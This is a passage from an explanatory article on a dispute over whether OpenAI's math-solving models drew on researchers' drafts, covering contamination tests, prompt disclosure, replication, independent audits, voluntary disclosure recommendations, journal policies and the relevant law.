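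A search of the training data has to cover more than the original text, because a company might train on summaries, ratings or rewritten versions of conversations. A search for exact wording would miss these, for the same reasons that tracing tools fail to follow renamed code. Researchers could plant an invented term in a draft and later test whether a model completes it. A completion would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the draft, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it wasn't. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on its unreleased model.

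Prompts and transcripts could show whether people steered the agents, which is a separate question. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Buckmaster says he was first told that the model had simply been given the problem statement, and that he learned during the call that people had been more involved. OpenAI's published account describes follow-up prompts, which its staff had Codex compile from the agents' intermediate results. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, so a reader would need software to search them, but would at least know what to look for.

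The most direct test would be to rerun the same prompts on a model whose training data ended before the first drafts. If it found the same proof, the drafts were clearly unnecessary, though they might still have helped the original run. A failure would be harder to interpret because an older model is usually weaker. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that claims about OpenAI's later results should count as unverified until people can replicate them with the released model. Replication would confirm what the model can do but not where it learned it, since a model trained on the drafts would replicate the result too.

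An outside auditor could inspect private records without making them public, but the auditor has to be independent. When the Royal Society investigated in 1712 whether Leibniz had taken the calculus from Newton, it found for Newton, who was its president and had largely written the report himself. The audit also has to address the question in dispute. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, describes an outside group that examined OpenAI's material on Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Clay problem. The group first kept the material secret, and by the critic's account it mainly checked that the Lean version matched the claims in ordinary language. Even a sound check of this kind would not show where the ideas came from.

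### Disclosure rules and the law

The closest thing to a rule made in response to these events is a set of voluntary recommendations from the advisory panel that OpenAI consulted about its 722 manuscripts. OpenAI set up the panel in September 2026, after 25 Fields medallists criticised AI companies for "misaligned goals". The panel wants companies to disclose their prompts, the model and the computing costs, and to release results promptly through ordinary academic channels. It also asks them not to turn results into marketing exercises, as Business Standard reports. In its October release, OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI has also said that the panel will not advise it on how fast to pursue new results, so the panel has no say over a race like the one in September.

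These recommendations would have helped with only part of the Navier–Stokes dispute. Full prompts would show what OpenAI's staff told the agents, but readers can't tell from a model's name and computing costs whose drafts it was trained on.

TRT Haber reports that Elsevier and Nature have tightened their policies and insist that AI remain an assistant, with people fully responsible for the research. Such a rule would give a journal grounds to ask Anthropic's scientists about Mestre, because it makes authors answerable for what their AI tools produce, but it does not restrict what a tool's owner may do with an author's draft.

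According to Im, the law offers researchers limited help. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not the ideas or methods in it. Trade secret law can protect ideas that have commercial value because they are secret, but a court might decide that uploading a draft gave up the secrecy. The company's terms of service may allow it to keep users' inputs for internal purposes. Some courts treat a privacy policy as a notice rather than a contract, although the US Federal Trade Commission can still act against a misleading one. A researcher who won such a case would get damages or an order against the company, but neither would establish who found the result first.
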